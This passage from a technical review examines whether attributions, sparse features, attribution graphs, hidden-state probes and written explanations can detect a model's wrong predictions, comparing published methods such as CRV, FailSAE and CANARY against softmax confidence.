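$$F(v, x, \phi) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[v \in V(x_i)]\,\phi_i$$

Each attribution feature is the sum of the attribution scores of words that share a property, such as being a proper noun in the question. If "Marie" scores 0.30 and "Curie" 0.25, that feature is 0.55. The full method has 78 of these features, one each for the question, the passage and the answer, and one for each of 25 word types within each. It combines them with 78 features that describe the same word types without attributions, and with seven basic features, which are the model's five highest probabilities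 and the lengths of the passage and the answer. A random forest then learns from 500 labelled examples from the new dataset which combinations of features go with right answers.

Ye and Durrett rank the answers by the calibrator's score and plot the F1 of the answers kept as coverage increases. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. The table shows the area under this curve, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. A random ranking would give roughly the model's average F1, shown in the first row.

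| Score used to rank the answers | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average F1) | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Highest probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven basic features | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Basic features and word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same with SHAP | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| The same with LIME | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the calibrator with LIME and the one with the same features but no attributions, because both use the model's probabilities and the same 500 labels. LIME improved the area by about 6.4 points on SQuAD-Adv, 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA. On SQuAD-Adv, the best quarter of the answers had an average F1 of 92.3 with LIME and 82.9 without it, which is a large difference for someone who only needs answers to some questions.

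The calibrator's most important feature on SQuAD-Adv was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, as the Marie Curie example would suggest. On the other two datasets, it was the model's own probability.

Ye and Durrett also took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on two related tasks, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model did badly, with accuracies of about 50% and 57%. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so knowing that the model is wrong is enough to know the right answer, and the calibrator is in effect a new classifier. Nearly all its improvement over the original model came from the labels, the probabilities and the word types. Without attributions it reached 74.0% and 71.8%, and adding LIME raised this to 75.0% and 73.6%.

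### Does the calibrator work on new material?

A calibrator trained on one dataset was sometimes useful on another. The LIME version trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.7 for the model's highest probability. The one trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 76.7. But calibrators trained on either dataset did worse than the highest probability on SQuAD-Adv, and the one trained on SQuAD-Adv did worse than the highest probability on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

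The results were better when the training examples included ordinary SQuAD questions. Ye and Durrett trained a calibrator on a mixture of SQuAD and TriviaQA, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv, which contains a kind of trick question the calibrator had never seen. Adding LIME attributions raised its score from 85.3 to 90.9, while the highest probability alone scored 85.0.

The method requires a lot of computation because LIME and SHAP need about 2,000 extra runs of the model for each question. If the user can retrain the model, the same 500 labels can be better used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on them and then ranking by the highest probability gave areas of 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the calibrator. The calibrator was better only on TriviaQA, by about one point.

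RoBERTa is now an old model, but more recent work also trains a second model on attributions. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) applies this idea to detecting attacks on computer networks. The second model receives the original features, their SHAP values and the sorted class probabilities, and estimates how uncertain the first model's prediction is. The first model is built from decision trees, for which exact SHAP values are quick to compute, so computation time is much less of a problem than with RoBERTa.

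Other work still compares new methods against confidence. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) calls the highest softmax probability a strong baseline but says that overconfidence makes it less reliable. The paper describes several attempts to improve on this baseline, such as training on artificial examples of failure. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 study that combined explanation quality with confidence on chest X-rays from a single dataset and reported only marginal gains.

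### Turning attributions into a confidence score

An attribution can also guide a search for changes that would alter the prediction. Jha, Raj and colleagues proposed this in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their score needs no labels, no training data and no second model. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution $A_j$ for each input feature $x_j$, using integrated gradients or a version of SHAP.
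2. Give each feature a probability of being changed:

$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

3. Create many variants of the input, replacing features with their baseline values according to these probabilities.
4. Run the model on the variants. The confidence is the share that keep the original prediction.

If 700 of 1,000 variants keep the prediction, for example, the confidence is 0.7.

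With integrated gradients and a baseline of zero, dividing a feature's attribution by its value $x_j$ gives the model's average slope for that feature along the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose three features have values 2, 1 and 1 and attributions 8, 3 and 1. The slopes are 4, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The search therefore focuses on the features to which the model is most sensitive. This helps because an image has too many pixels to test at random.

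Jha and colleagues expect wrong predictions on unusual or manipulated inputs to depend on a small number of very influential features. In one example, a sticker makes the network classify a photograph of a sailing boat as a banana. After they masked the top 4% of the attributions, the network classified many variants as a boat again. Without the sticker, the same masking did not change the prediction. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster about the method, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed the labels of nearly 80% of images with such stickers.

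The score was also lower on unfamiliar images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the score was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, but for only 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of pictures of letters.

These tests provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes. A digit classifier is always wrong about a picture of a shirt, so a detector can succeed by detecting that the picture is not a digit. In the 2019 reviews published with the paper, a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference asked for the error AUROC on misclassified examples, which the final paper doesn't give. The reviewer also saw a comparison with Platt scaling, a standard way to calibrate a model's probabilities using held-out examples, but was not convinced that the new score was better. The reviewer suggested combining the two, which would have tested how much the new score improves error detection over confidence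 alone.

The score could also miss confident errors far from the boundary, such as the husky in the snow, because, like the size of an explanation, it measures how easily a prediction changes. A correct prediction that depends on one small detail could get a low score.

### A useful signal that explains nothing

CANARY, a detector that Shin and Kim published in October 2026, uses some of the information in an image classifier's features that is missing from the confidence score, and it doesn't need a heatmap.

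CANARY takes the model's representation of an image just before the final layer (768 numbers for ViT-B/16) and removes the 512 directions along which correctly classified training images vary most, since these mostly duplicate the information in the model's confidence. It then measures the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest remainder among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class.

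Next, CANARY converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, so that they are on the same scale. Let $s_r$ be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and $s_m$ the corresponding percentile for confidence. The final score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w)\ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ comes from ordinary validation images and then stays fixed. If $w$ is 0.7, for example, an image with $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.05$ scores −1.26, and one with $s_m = 0.4$ and $s_r = 0.6$ scores −0.79. The second prediction is more reliable according to CANARY, although the classifier's confidence in it is lower.

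Shin and Kim tested each of five classifiers on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, including blurred photographs, drawings, and photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. The CANARY detector matched or improved on the error AUROC of softmax confidence in 379 of these 385 combinations, and fell short by at most 0.0002 in the other six. None of the 19 other detectors they tried was as dependable, and several were much worse than confidence in some conditions.

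CANARY's average gains were small. Error AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16, from 0.853 to 0.858 for ConvNeXt-B, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, which had the weakest confidence. All three gains are below the 0.011 that the X-ray study ruled out for enrichment, so that study doesn't rule out a benefit as small as CANARY's. CANARY stands out because its gain was positive almost everywhere, without using any labels from the new conditions.

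CANARY's score shows that an image is unusual for its predicted class, but it isn't an explanation, because it doesn't show which part of the image is unusual or why the classifier chose that class. When Shin and Kim replaced the original decomposition with sparse features, which are more interpretable because they often correspond to recognisable concepts, the distance score did about two points worse. They suggest that each image activates a different set of sparse features, which makes images of the same class harder to compare.

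CANARY can also miss an error when an image looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because the image's features will be close to those of that class and the distance will be small. For example, a blood vessel that looks exactly like a nodule would probably pass both CANARY and a heatmap check.

### Why attributions helped with questions but not with X-rays

The quality of the confidence baseline accounts for part of the difference. In Ye and Durrett's experiments, ranking by the highest probability improved on a random order by only 2.9 points on SQuAD-Adv, but by 14.6 on TriviaQA and 9.4 on HotpotQA. LIME helped most on SQuAD-Adv and least on TriviaQA. CANARY's gains were also larger for classifiers with weaker confidence baselines. But a weak baseline doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. On the X-rays, confidence had an error AUROC of just 0.61 to 0.69 for flags, and enrichment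 still added nothing.

The cause of the errors also matters. Every SQuAD-Adv passage contains one deliberate trap, and a model misled by it tends to give too little weight to the names in the question. X-ray errors have many causes, including ambiguous shadows, wrong labels and differences between machines, and these causes may have no common effect on the heatmap.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, show how much the type of error can change the result. Their score compares the pattern of activity across a network's layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class. They tested it on VGG16 and ViT-B/16, two classifiers that sort photographs into 100 classes, and included images that attackers had subtly changed to fool the classifiers. The AUROC in the table measures how well each score separates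 ordinary correct predictions from the errors in each row.

| Type of error | Softmax confidence: VGG16, ViT | Layer score: VGG16, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.87 |
| Attack that barely changes the answer (CW) | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Attack that makes the wrong answer confident (PGD) | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.79, 0.87 |

Softmax confidence detected ordinary mistakes better than the layer score did, but it was useless against the PGD attack, which is designed to produce confident errors. Testing only this attack would make the layer score look far superior.

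A third difference is whether the test used labels from the new setting. Ye and Durrett used 500 labelled examples from the new dataset for their main results, whereas the planned X-ray test used only labels from the original hospital. The failed transfers to and from SQuAD-Adv suggest that attributions often need labels from the new setting. Those labels aren't always enough, because in the X-ray study refitting on local cases helped with missed findings but not with wrong flags.

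Finally, Ye and Durrett's features use much more knowledge of the task. They separate names from verbs and the question from the passage, and the random forest can learn a different rule for each. Enrichment reduces a heatmap to a single number and applies the same rule to every finding. A closer equivalent for X-rays would measure the attribution to the heart, each lung and the surrounding tissue separately, and learn which of them matter for each finding. For example, a prediction of an enlarged heart should depend on the heart's outline, while a heatmap for a collapsed lung should highlight the edge of that lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not test such a detector, so their result is stronger evidence against checking whether a heatmap is on the chest than against attributions in general.

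## Do a model's internal features and circuits separate right from wrong decisions?

An attribution shows which parts of an input mattered, but not what the model computed from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation by breaking a network's internal activations into pieces that people can recognise. Like heatmaps, these activations depend only on the input and the model, so the same limit applies to how well any score based on them can rank predictions. But they contain far more information than a confidence score or a heatmap, and a program can search all of it for signs of error.

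### Sparse features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Each layer of a language model represents a word as a list of several thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite such a list $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

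Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises many active entries. Each entry of $z$ is a sparse feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In an image model, a photograph of a wolf might activate a "snow" feature at 3, a "fur" feature at 1, and almost nothing else.

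A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it imitates one step of the model's computation. Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input. The transcoder can then replace the block, so that the computation passes through sparse features.

An attribution graph connects these features. Its nodes are the input words, the active features and the candidate next words, and each edge is weighted by how strongly one node influences another. For the text "14 + 7 =", a graph might have an edge from the plus sign to an addition feature and another from that feature to "21".

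### Checking reasoning steps by their graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether such graphs differ between right and wrong steps of reasoning. Their method, developed at Meta, is called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It has four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for every MLP block of the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and put it in the block's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
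2. For each step of reasoning the model writes, build an attribution graph at the last token (a word or part of a word), tracing influence backwards from the likeliest next tokens.
3. Keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarise them as a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features, how strongly they are active, which layers they are in and how densely they are connected.
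4. Train a classifier on these numbers, using steps labelled correct or incorrect.

The steps came from Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. For the first two tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on it. They also discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

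CRV detected errors with an AUROC of 0.759 on Boolean steps, 0.925 on arithmetic and 0.702 on GSM8K, compared with 0.588, 0.765 and 0.626 for the best of ten baselines on each task. The best baseline was the highest softmax probability on Boolean steps and an energy score on the other two tasks. The energy score, $-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ are the logits, depends on the overall size of the logits, which softmax cancels out.

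These would still be noisy detectors in practice, because errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct steps too. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors but raise about 3,660 false alarms. On the other two tasks, catching 95% of the errors requires flagging about 80% of the correct steps.

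The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. The table shows its error AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline, for comparison | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

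After training on arithmetic, CRV did worse on GSM8K than the energy score, which needs no training. After training on Boolean steps, it scored below 0.5 on GSM8K, so it tended to rate wrong steps as more likely to be correct than right ones. Heatmap enrichment similarly reversed its meaning between hospitals. Training CRV on all three tasks mostly solved the problem, but this requires labelled errors from every task where the detector will be used.

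*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a similar difference when a model answers questions using retrieved documents. Attribution graphs of correct and incorrect answers had clearly different structures. The comparison used 500 answers of each kind per dataset, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise when errors are less common.

### What the graph classifier may be detecting

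CRV's input includes the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy of the output, so some of its success could come from ordinary confidence. An ablation on arithmetic suggests that most of its success comes from other features. Removing the group of features that contains these two measures lowered the error AUROC from 0.925 to 0.896. Removing the statistics about individual nodes lowered it to 0.883, and removing those about the graph's connections lowered it to 0.909. The groups overlap in what they measure, but CRV still scored well above the best baseline without direct access to confidence.

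The size of CRV's gain over confidence measures is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a detector on the confidence measures combined, and they report the ablation only for arithmetic, where CRV worked best. The confidence baselines also used only the output at the last token of each step, so they could miss low confidence in an earlier digit.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model began writing the step in question. The error AUROC was 0.687 on Boolean steps, 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. A good part of the signal is therefore present before the mistake appears. The model may already have planned a wrong step, or the classifier may recognise situations in which the next step is difficult. The graph of the finished step was more informative on the two artificial tasks, which fits the idea that a faulty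 calculation leaves a trace, but it added nothing on GSM8K.

Difficulty can't fully explain CRV's advantage, which remained when Zhao and colleagues compared arithmetic expressions with the same number of operators. But steps within an expression also differ in difficulty, and no baseline used simple properties of the step's text, such as the size of its numbers.

The GSM8K labels are another weak point because they rely on the larger language model's judgement. People who checked a sample of that model's labels on the artificial tasks agreed with 84% of them. Most disagreements concerned steps after a first mistake, which the final data leave out. But only 6.6% of GSM8K steps are labelled incorrect, so even a few mislabelled steps matter.

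The graphs also describe a modified model, in which transcoders only approximate the blocks they replace. The graphs have "error" nodes for influence that doesn't pass through a transcoder feature, and CRV's input includes the influence of these nodes. If the transcoders fit unusual steps badly and unusual steps are more often wrong, the classifier could detect wrong steps from the poor fit. That would work as a warning but wouldn't show what went wrong in the original model.

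### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. When asked to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7, and got 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer.

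In a second example, (-(5+(4\*9))), the model reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, giving the correct −41.

These examples show that the features influenced what the model wrote, but not that CRV can repair errors in general, because they are two chosen cases and the researchers knew the right answers. A feature in the last layer acts directly on the scores for the next word, so setting it to zero may simply have made "Multiply" less likely. That helped here, but the corrected solution needs a multiplication one step later, where the same change might have caused a mistake. A fairer test would apply the intervention to every flagged step, including the many false alarms, and count how many answers it repairs and how many it breaks.

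### Features that learn to predict failure

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used sparse features to detect errors in image classification. Their main test model was CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They trained the detector in three stages. First, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features to reconstruct activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Next, they froze the autoencoder and trained a small network to predict from the 300 most active features whether CLIP was right. Finally, they trained both together, which changed the features to make errors easier to predict.

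The detector distinguishes correct predictions from errors on ordinary images, on images corrupted by blur, noise or similar changes, and on images altered by an attacker. The table gives the error AUROC for all three kinds combined on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs, and on ImageNet. SuperMentor, the strongest competitor, is a separate network trained to predict the classifier's errors.

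| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations without sparse features | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Sparse features, without the third stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| FailSAE, all three stages | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |

Sparse features helped, but the larger improvement came from the third stage, which adjusts the features using labelled errors and adds training data. The final features therefore partly reflect the error labels, not just how CLIP works.

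The four baselines did not include plain confidence. It would also have been at a disadvantage on this mixture of errors, because some of the images came from the PGD attack. Softmax confidence was almost useless against that attack in experiments by Capelli and colleagues, whereas a detector can do well on such images by recognising the attack. The published AUROCs don't show how FailSAE compares with confidence on ordinary mistakes, which matter most to someone using an ordinary classifier.

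Ma, Liu and Zhu also looked at which features were active when CLIP failed. They called a feature class-specific if the ten images that activated it most came from few classes, and ambiguous or style-related if those images came from many. Of the 1,000 features most often active in correct predictions, 703 were class-specific, compared with 586 for ordinary mistakes, 616 for corrupted images and 627 for attacked ones. For example, when pictures of triumphal arches were corrupted, a feature for the underside of the arch was no longer among the most active.

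This is a plausible description of a failure, but it may largely restate low confidence. If the features for "triumphal arch" are weak, the score for that class will probably be low too. The counts are also totals over many images, so they don't measure how well the shift separates individual predictions. Many features are also hard to interpret. When the researchers inspected the 5% of features with the strongest activations, only about a quarter had a recognisable concept tied to one class.

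FailSAE can also attempt to correct errors. In one example, CLIP labelled a truck as an automobile, and setting the automobile features to zero changed the answer to "truck". Suppressing the predicted class tends to promote the runner-up even when the first answer was right, so the method depends on the detector correctly identifying errors. For attacks that paste a patch onto the image, FailSAE used the detector to search for the region to cover, which recovered 81% of failures on ImageNet.

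### Missing tumour concepts in cancer scans

A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to a tumour. The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, $2|A \cap B|/(|A| + |B|)$, where $A$ is the marked region and $B$ the true one. If both contain 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 0.5. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts a segmentation as a failure when the score is at or below a set threshold.

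Researchers adapted MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, to prostate and pancreatic cancer and trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers. In failed cases, fewer features were active and their activations were weaker. Features for parts of the prostate were active in both good and bad segmentations, but in the paper's example a tumour feature was strong only in the good one. The researchers then trained a classifier on labelled failures to learn which combinations of features predicted a bad result.

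The strongest result came from Prostate158, a set of 158 MRI scans that the researchers did not use for training or adjustment. The classifier detected errors with an AUROC of 0.736, while four confidence measures scored between 0.480 and 0.531. Unlike in the chest X-ray study, the explanation-based detector kept working on new data when the confidence measures did not.

The confidence baselines may have been unusually weak, though. Each reduced the model's confidence across thousands of pixels to one number per scan. One baseline used the highest probability, which may hardly vary between scans because almost every scan contains background about which the model is certain. Its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance. Unlike the concept classifier, none of the baselines learned from labelled failures. A detector trained on the model's confidence within and around the marked tumour would be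 a closer comparison.

Lesion size could also contribute. Small tumours tend to get low Dice scores, because an error of a few pixels is a large share of the tumour, and they may also activate fewer tumour features. Ma, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies features that occur with failures, not features that cause them. They can use the classifier to delete suspicious patches from a predicted tumour, which improved the segmentations they show. Deletion can remove a false tumour but can't restore one the model missed.

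### Do the features reveal errors without labels?

CRV, FailSAE and the segmentation detector all learned from examples already labelled right or wrong, as Ye and Durrett's calibrator did using attributions. The three methods' success shows that internal activity contains information about errors, but not that a person looking at a graph or a list of active features would recognise an error.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier uses totals and averages and ignores what the individual features mean. It might flag a step because the graph is unusually sparse, but it can't check whether an addition feature was active when the problem called for addition. In the order-of-operations example, people supplied that part of the explanation. People can't interpret some of the most predictive features in the cancer study, so those features can help flag a possible error but not explain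 it.

The cancer study's results suggest that the number of active features might work as a score without labels. On Prostate158, the average counts for good and bad segmentations differed by about 1.2 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, that difference would give an AUROC of about 0.80, higher than the trained classifier's 0.736. The real distributions may not fit that assumption, and Ma, Peng and colleagues don't report the count's AUROC. This would be easy to test, and if the count worked on several datasets, that would be better evidence that failures are visible in the features themselves.

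Confident errors are a harder test. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions by correctness and by the entropy of the answer probabilities, then compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 255 features were more active for the confident errors but not tied to uncertainty. The differences were below 0.8 standard deviations, so under the same bell-curve assumption, any one of these features would have an AUROC of at most about 0.71.

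Patel and colleagues also tested 137 of these features by suppressing them, and 68% produced almost no change in accuracy. A feature that doesn't cause an error can still help detect it, but it doesn't explain why the model was wrong. The classification is also fragile, since only 7.5% of the features stayed in the same category when the researchers compared the more and less confident halves of the answers instead of the most and least confident quarters.

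Three other features did better. Together they predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79, and declining to answer 47% of the questions raised accuracy on the rest from 62% to 81%. But these features respond to uncertainty as well as to error, so this result alone doesn't show that they predict correctness better than the model's confidence does.

Information about errors seems to be spread across many features. In GPT-2, a small language model, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that no single sparse feature explained even 6% of the variance in correctness, while a linear probe explained over 35%. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, often without first breaking them into features. The comparison isn't exact, because the sparse features came from a middle layer and the probes worked best at a later one. Still, it suggests that auditors are unlikely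 to find a single feature they could monitor for errors.

### Which reasoning failures the probes miss

Probes of a model's internal states may detect mistakes almost perfectly and still fail to predict wrong answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems, such as a result that was too large by one, and trained probes to tell the altered problems from the originals. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but they were close to chance at predicting which planted mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer. A planted mistake evidently leaves a clear trace whether or not the model recovers from it. Probes trained on the final outcome might do better, since these were trained only to detect the planted mistakes.

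In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on final answers, using the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. They also restarted the model from many points within each failed attempt to see how often it could still reach the right answer. The failures fell into three kinds. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning. In a near miss, it can still succeed at the end of the reasoning, so another try would often work. In the remaining cases, the model can succeed until one particular step, after which it almost never does.

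The probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks or revises its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The activations added some information, but the improvement was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that the probe missed, meaning it gave them at least a 50% chance of being right.

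| Kind of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

For the larger model, near misses made up only about 9% of the wrong answers, so the probe missed about 78% of all wrong answers. This is partly because of the 50% cutoff. More than 80% of all answers were right, so even a well-calibrated probe will often score a wrong one above 50%, and a higher cutoff would catch more errors of every kind. But the cutoff doesn't fully explain the difference between the kinds, since in the larger model an attempt lost at one step scored higher than a near miss 76% of the time.

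This pattern makes the probe less useful for catching errors that simpler methods miss. Asking the model again would be most likely to expose near misses, because a new attempt might give a different answer. The probe misses most capability gaps, which repetition can't fix.

This weakness may come more from the probe's training than from the model's activations. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same activations, using the success rates of the restarted attempts as labels. This probe reversed the order, scoring attempts lost at one step above near misses only 40% of the time, and was slightly worse at detecting errors overall. The two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

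None of the individual probes could reliably find the step at which an attempt was lost. With the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it in 46% of cases, compared with 47% for a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning. A misalignment in the stored data may have put the probes at a disadvantage, because in about half of the attempts the activations for the final step came from an earlier one. The correct answer was also uncertain, since the researchers located the critical step from only a few restarts at each point.

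Sparse features did help with a narrower task: distinguishing capability gaps from attempts that failed at one step, among attempts already known to be wrong. For the larger model, a classifier using transcoder features did this with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the same classifier using ordinary activations and 0.67 for the best baseline without any activations. Subhnil and colleagues suggest that the transcoders' much larger number of features may explain part of the advantage. They also cite a comparison across 113 classification tasks in which sparse features did no better on average than ordinary activations.

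## Does a language model's written reasoning give away its wrong answers?

Detectors that use a model's internal activations need access to the model itself and usually a set of labelled errors, but anyone who uses a language model can read the explanations it writes. The model may answer first and explain afterwards, or work through the problem before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length, and the resulting text, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words.

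### Checking an explanation against its source

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, checked whether explanations by OpenAI's InstructGPT were factual, meaning they agreed with the text in the prompt, and consistent, meaning they supported the model's answer. In one example, InstructGPT was asked how many chapters the most famous manga by the artist Yōko Shōji has. The prompt gave 24 for that manga and 64 for a different title. InstructGPT wrote that the famous manga has 64 chapters and answered 64, so its explanation was consistent but not factual. In another example, InstructGPT was asked which of two men was older. It correctly copied their birth years, 1835 and 1808, but then named the man born in 1835, so its explanation was factual but inconsistent.

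The clearest results come from 250 artificial puzzles. One of them includes the sentences "Mary hangs out with Danielle", "James hangs out with Thomas", "Danielle is a student" and "Thomas is a plumber", and asks who hangs out with a student. InstructGPT answered each puzzle first and then explained its answer. Factuality matched correctness in 89.6% of cases, meaning that a factual explanation came with a right answer or a non-factual one with a wrong answer. Consistency matched correctness in only 57.2% of cases, because 95.2% of the explanations were consistent. These percentages imply the following counts:

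| | 137 right answers | 113 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation not factual | 17 | 104 |
| Explanation not consistent | 3 | 9 |

Someone who rejected every answer with a non-factual explanation would catch 104 of the 113 errors but also reject 17 correct answers. As a yes-or-no score for detecting errors, factuality has an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for consistency.

Factuality works so well here because the text determines the answer, so an explanation consistent with a wrong answer must contain a false statement. To support the wrong answer "James", for example, an explanation has to claim something like "Thomas is a student", which the text contradicts. Most of the errors came with explanations that fit the answer, so a reader would have caught them only by comparing the explanation with the source.

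The explanations didn't have to be faithful to help reveal wrong answers. InstructGPT wrote them after answering, so they couldn't have influenced the answers. When it explained first, whether the explanation was true matched whether the answer was correct in only 66.5% of cases. Fewer explanations supported the answer (64.8%) in this order, so a wrong answer could more easily follow a true explanation.

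A program can check an explanation for one of the puzzles by looking for each of its sentences in the puzzle's text. Ye and Durrett used this check to go through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and accept the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Ordinary text is harder to check. For questions about longer passages, they measured how many of the explanation's words appeared in the best-matching paragraph. This measure can miss factual errors, because writing 64 instead of 24 in an explanation barely changes the score.

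The benefit was correspondingly smaller. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, a calibrator trained on 128 labelled examples reached 68.5% accuracy with a word-overlap score and 65.4% with the model's probabilities alone.

### Do explanations of wrong answers vary more?

Many questions come without a source to check against. An alternative is to ask the model again and see whether it gives the same explanation. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with ten paraphrases of each question, and separately with five random samples of the model's response to the original wording. If two explanations $a$ and $b$ have $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps, their agreement is

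$$\frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\left(\sum_i \max_j E(a_i,b_j)+\sum_j \max_i E(a_i,b_j)\right)$$

where $E$ is 1 if a separate language model judges that two steps entail each other, and 0 otherwise. For example, if two of the three steps in one explanation have a match in the other, and both steps of the other have a match in the first, the agreement is 4/5. The stability of an explanation is its average agreement with the new ones.

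Tanneru and colleagues report that correct answers had more stable explanations, but their statistical tests only weakly support this. They compared right and wrong answers for two models (InstructGPT and the newer GPT-3.5), five sets of questions and both ways of asking again, using 100 questions from each set. Only 4 of these 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, all for InstructGPT on arithmetic word problems. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the explanations of wrong answers were slightly more stable in all four comparisons.

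Even the clearest difference, with a t-statistic of 5.18, leaves a lot of overlap between right and wrong answers. If half of the 100 answers were wrong and stability followed a bell curve in each group, that difference would correspond to an error AUROC of about 0.77, and the largest difference for GPT-3.5 to about 0.60. The study also doesn't compare the stability of explanations with the simpler measure of how often the final answers agree.

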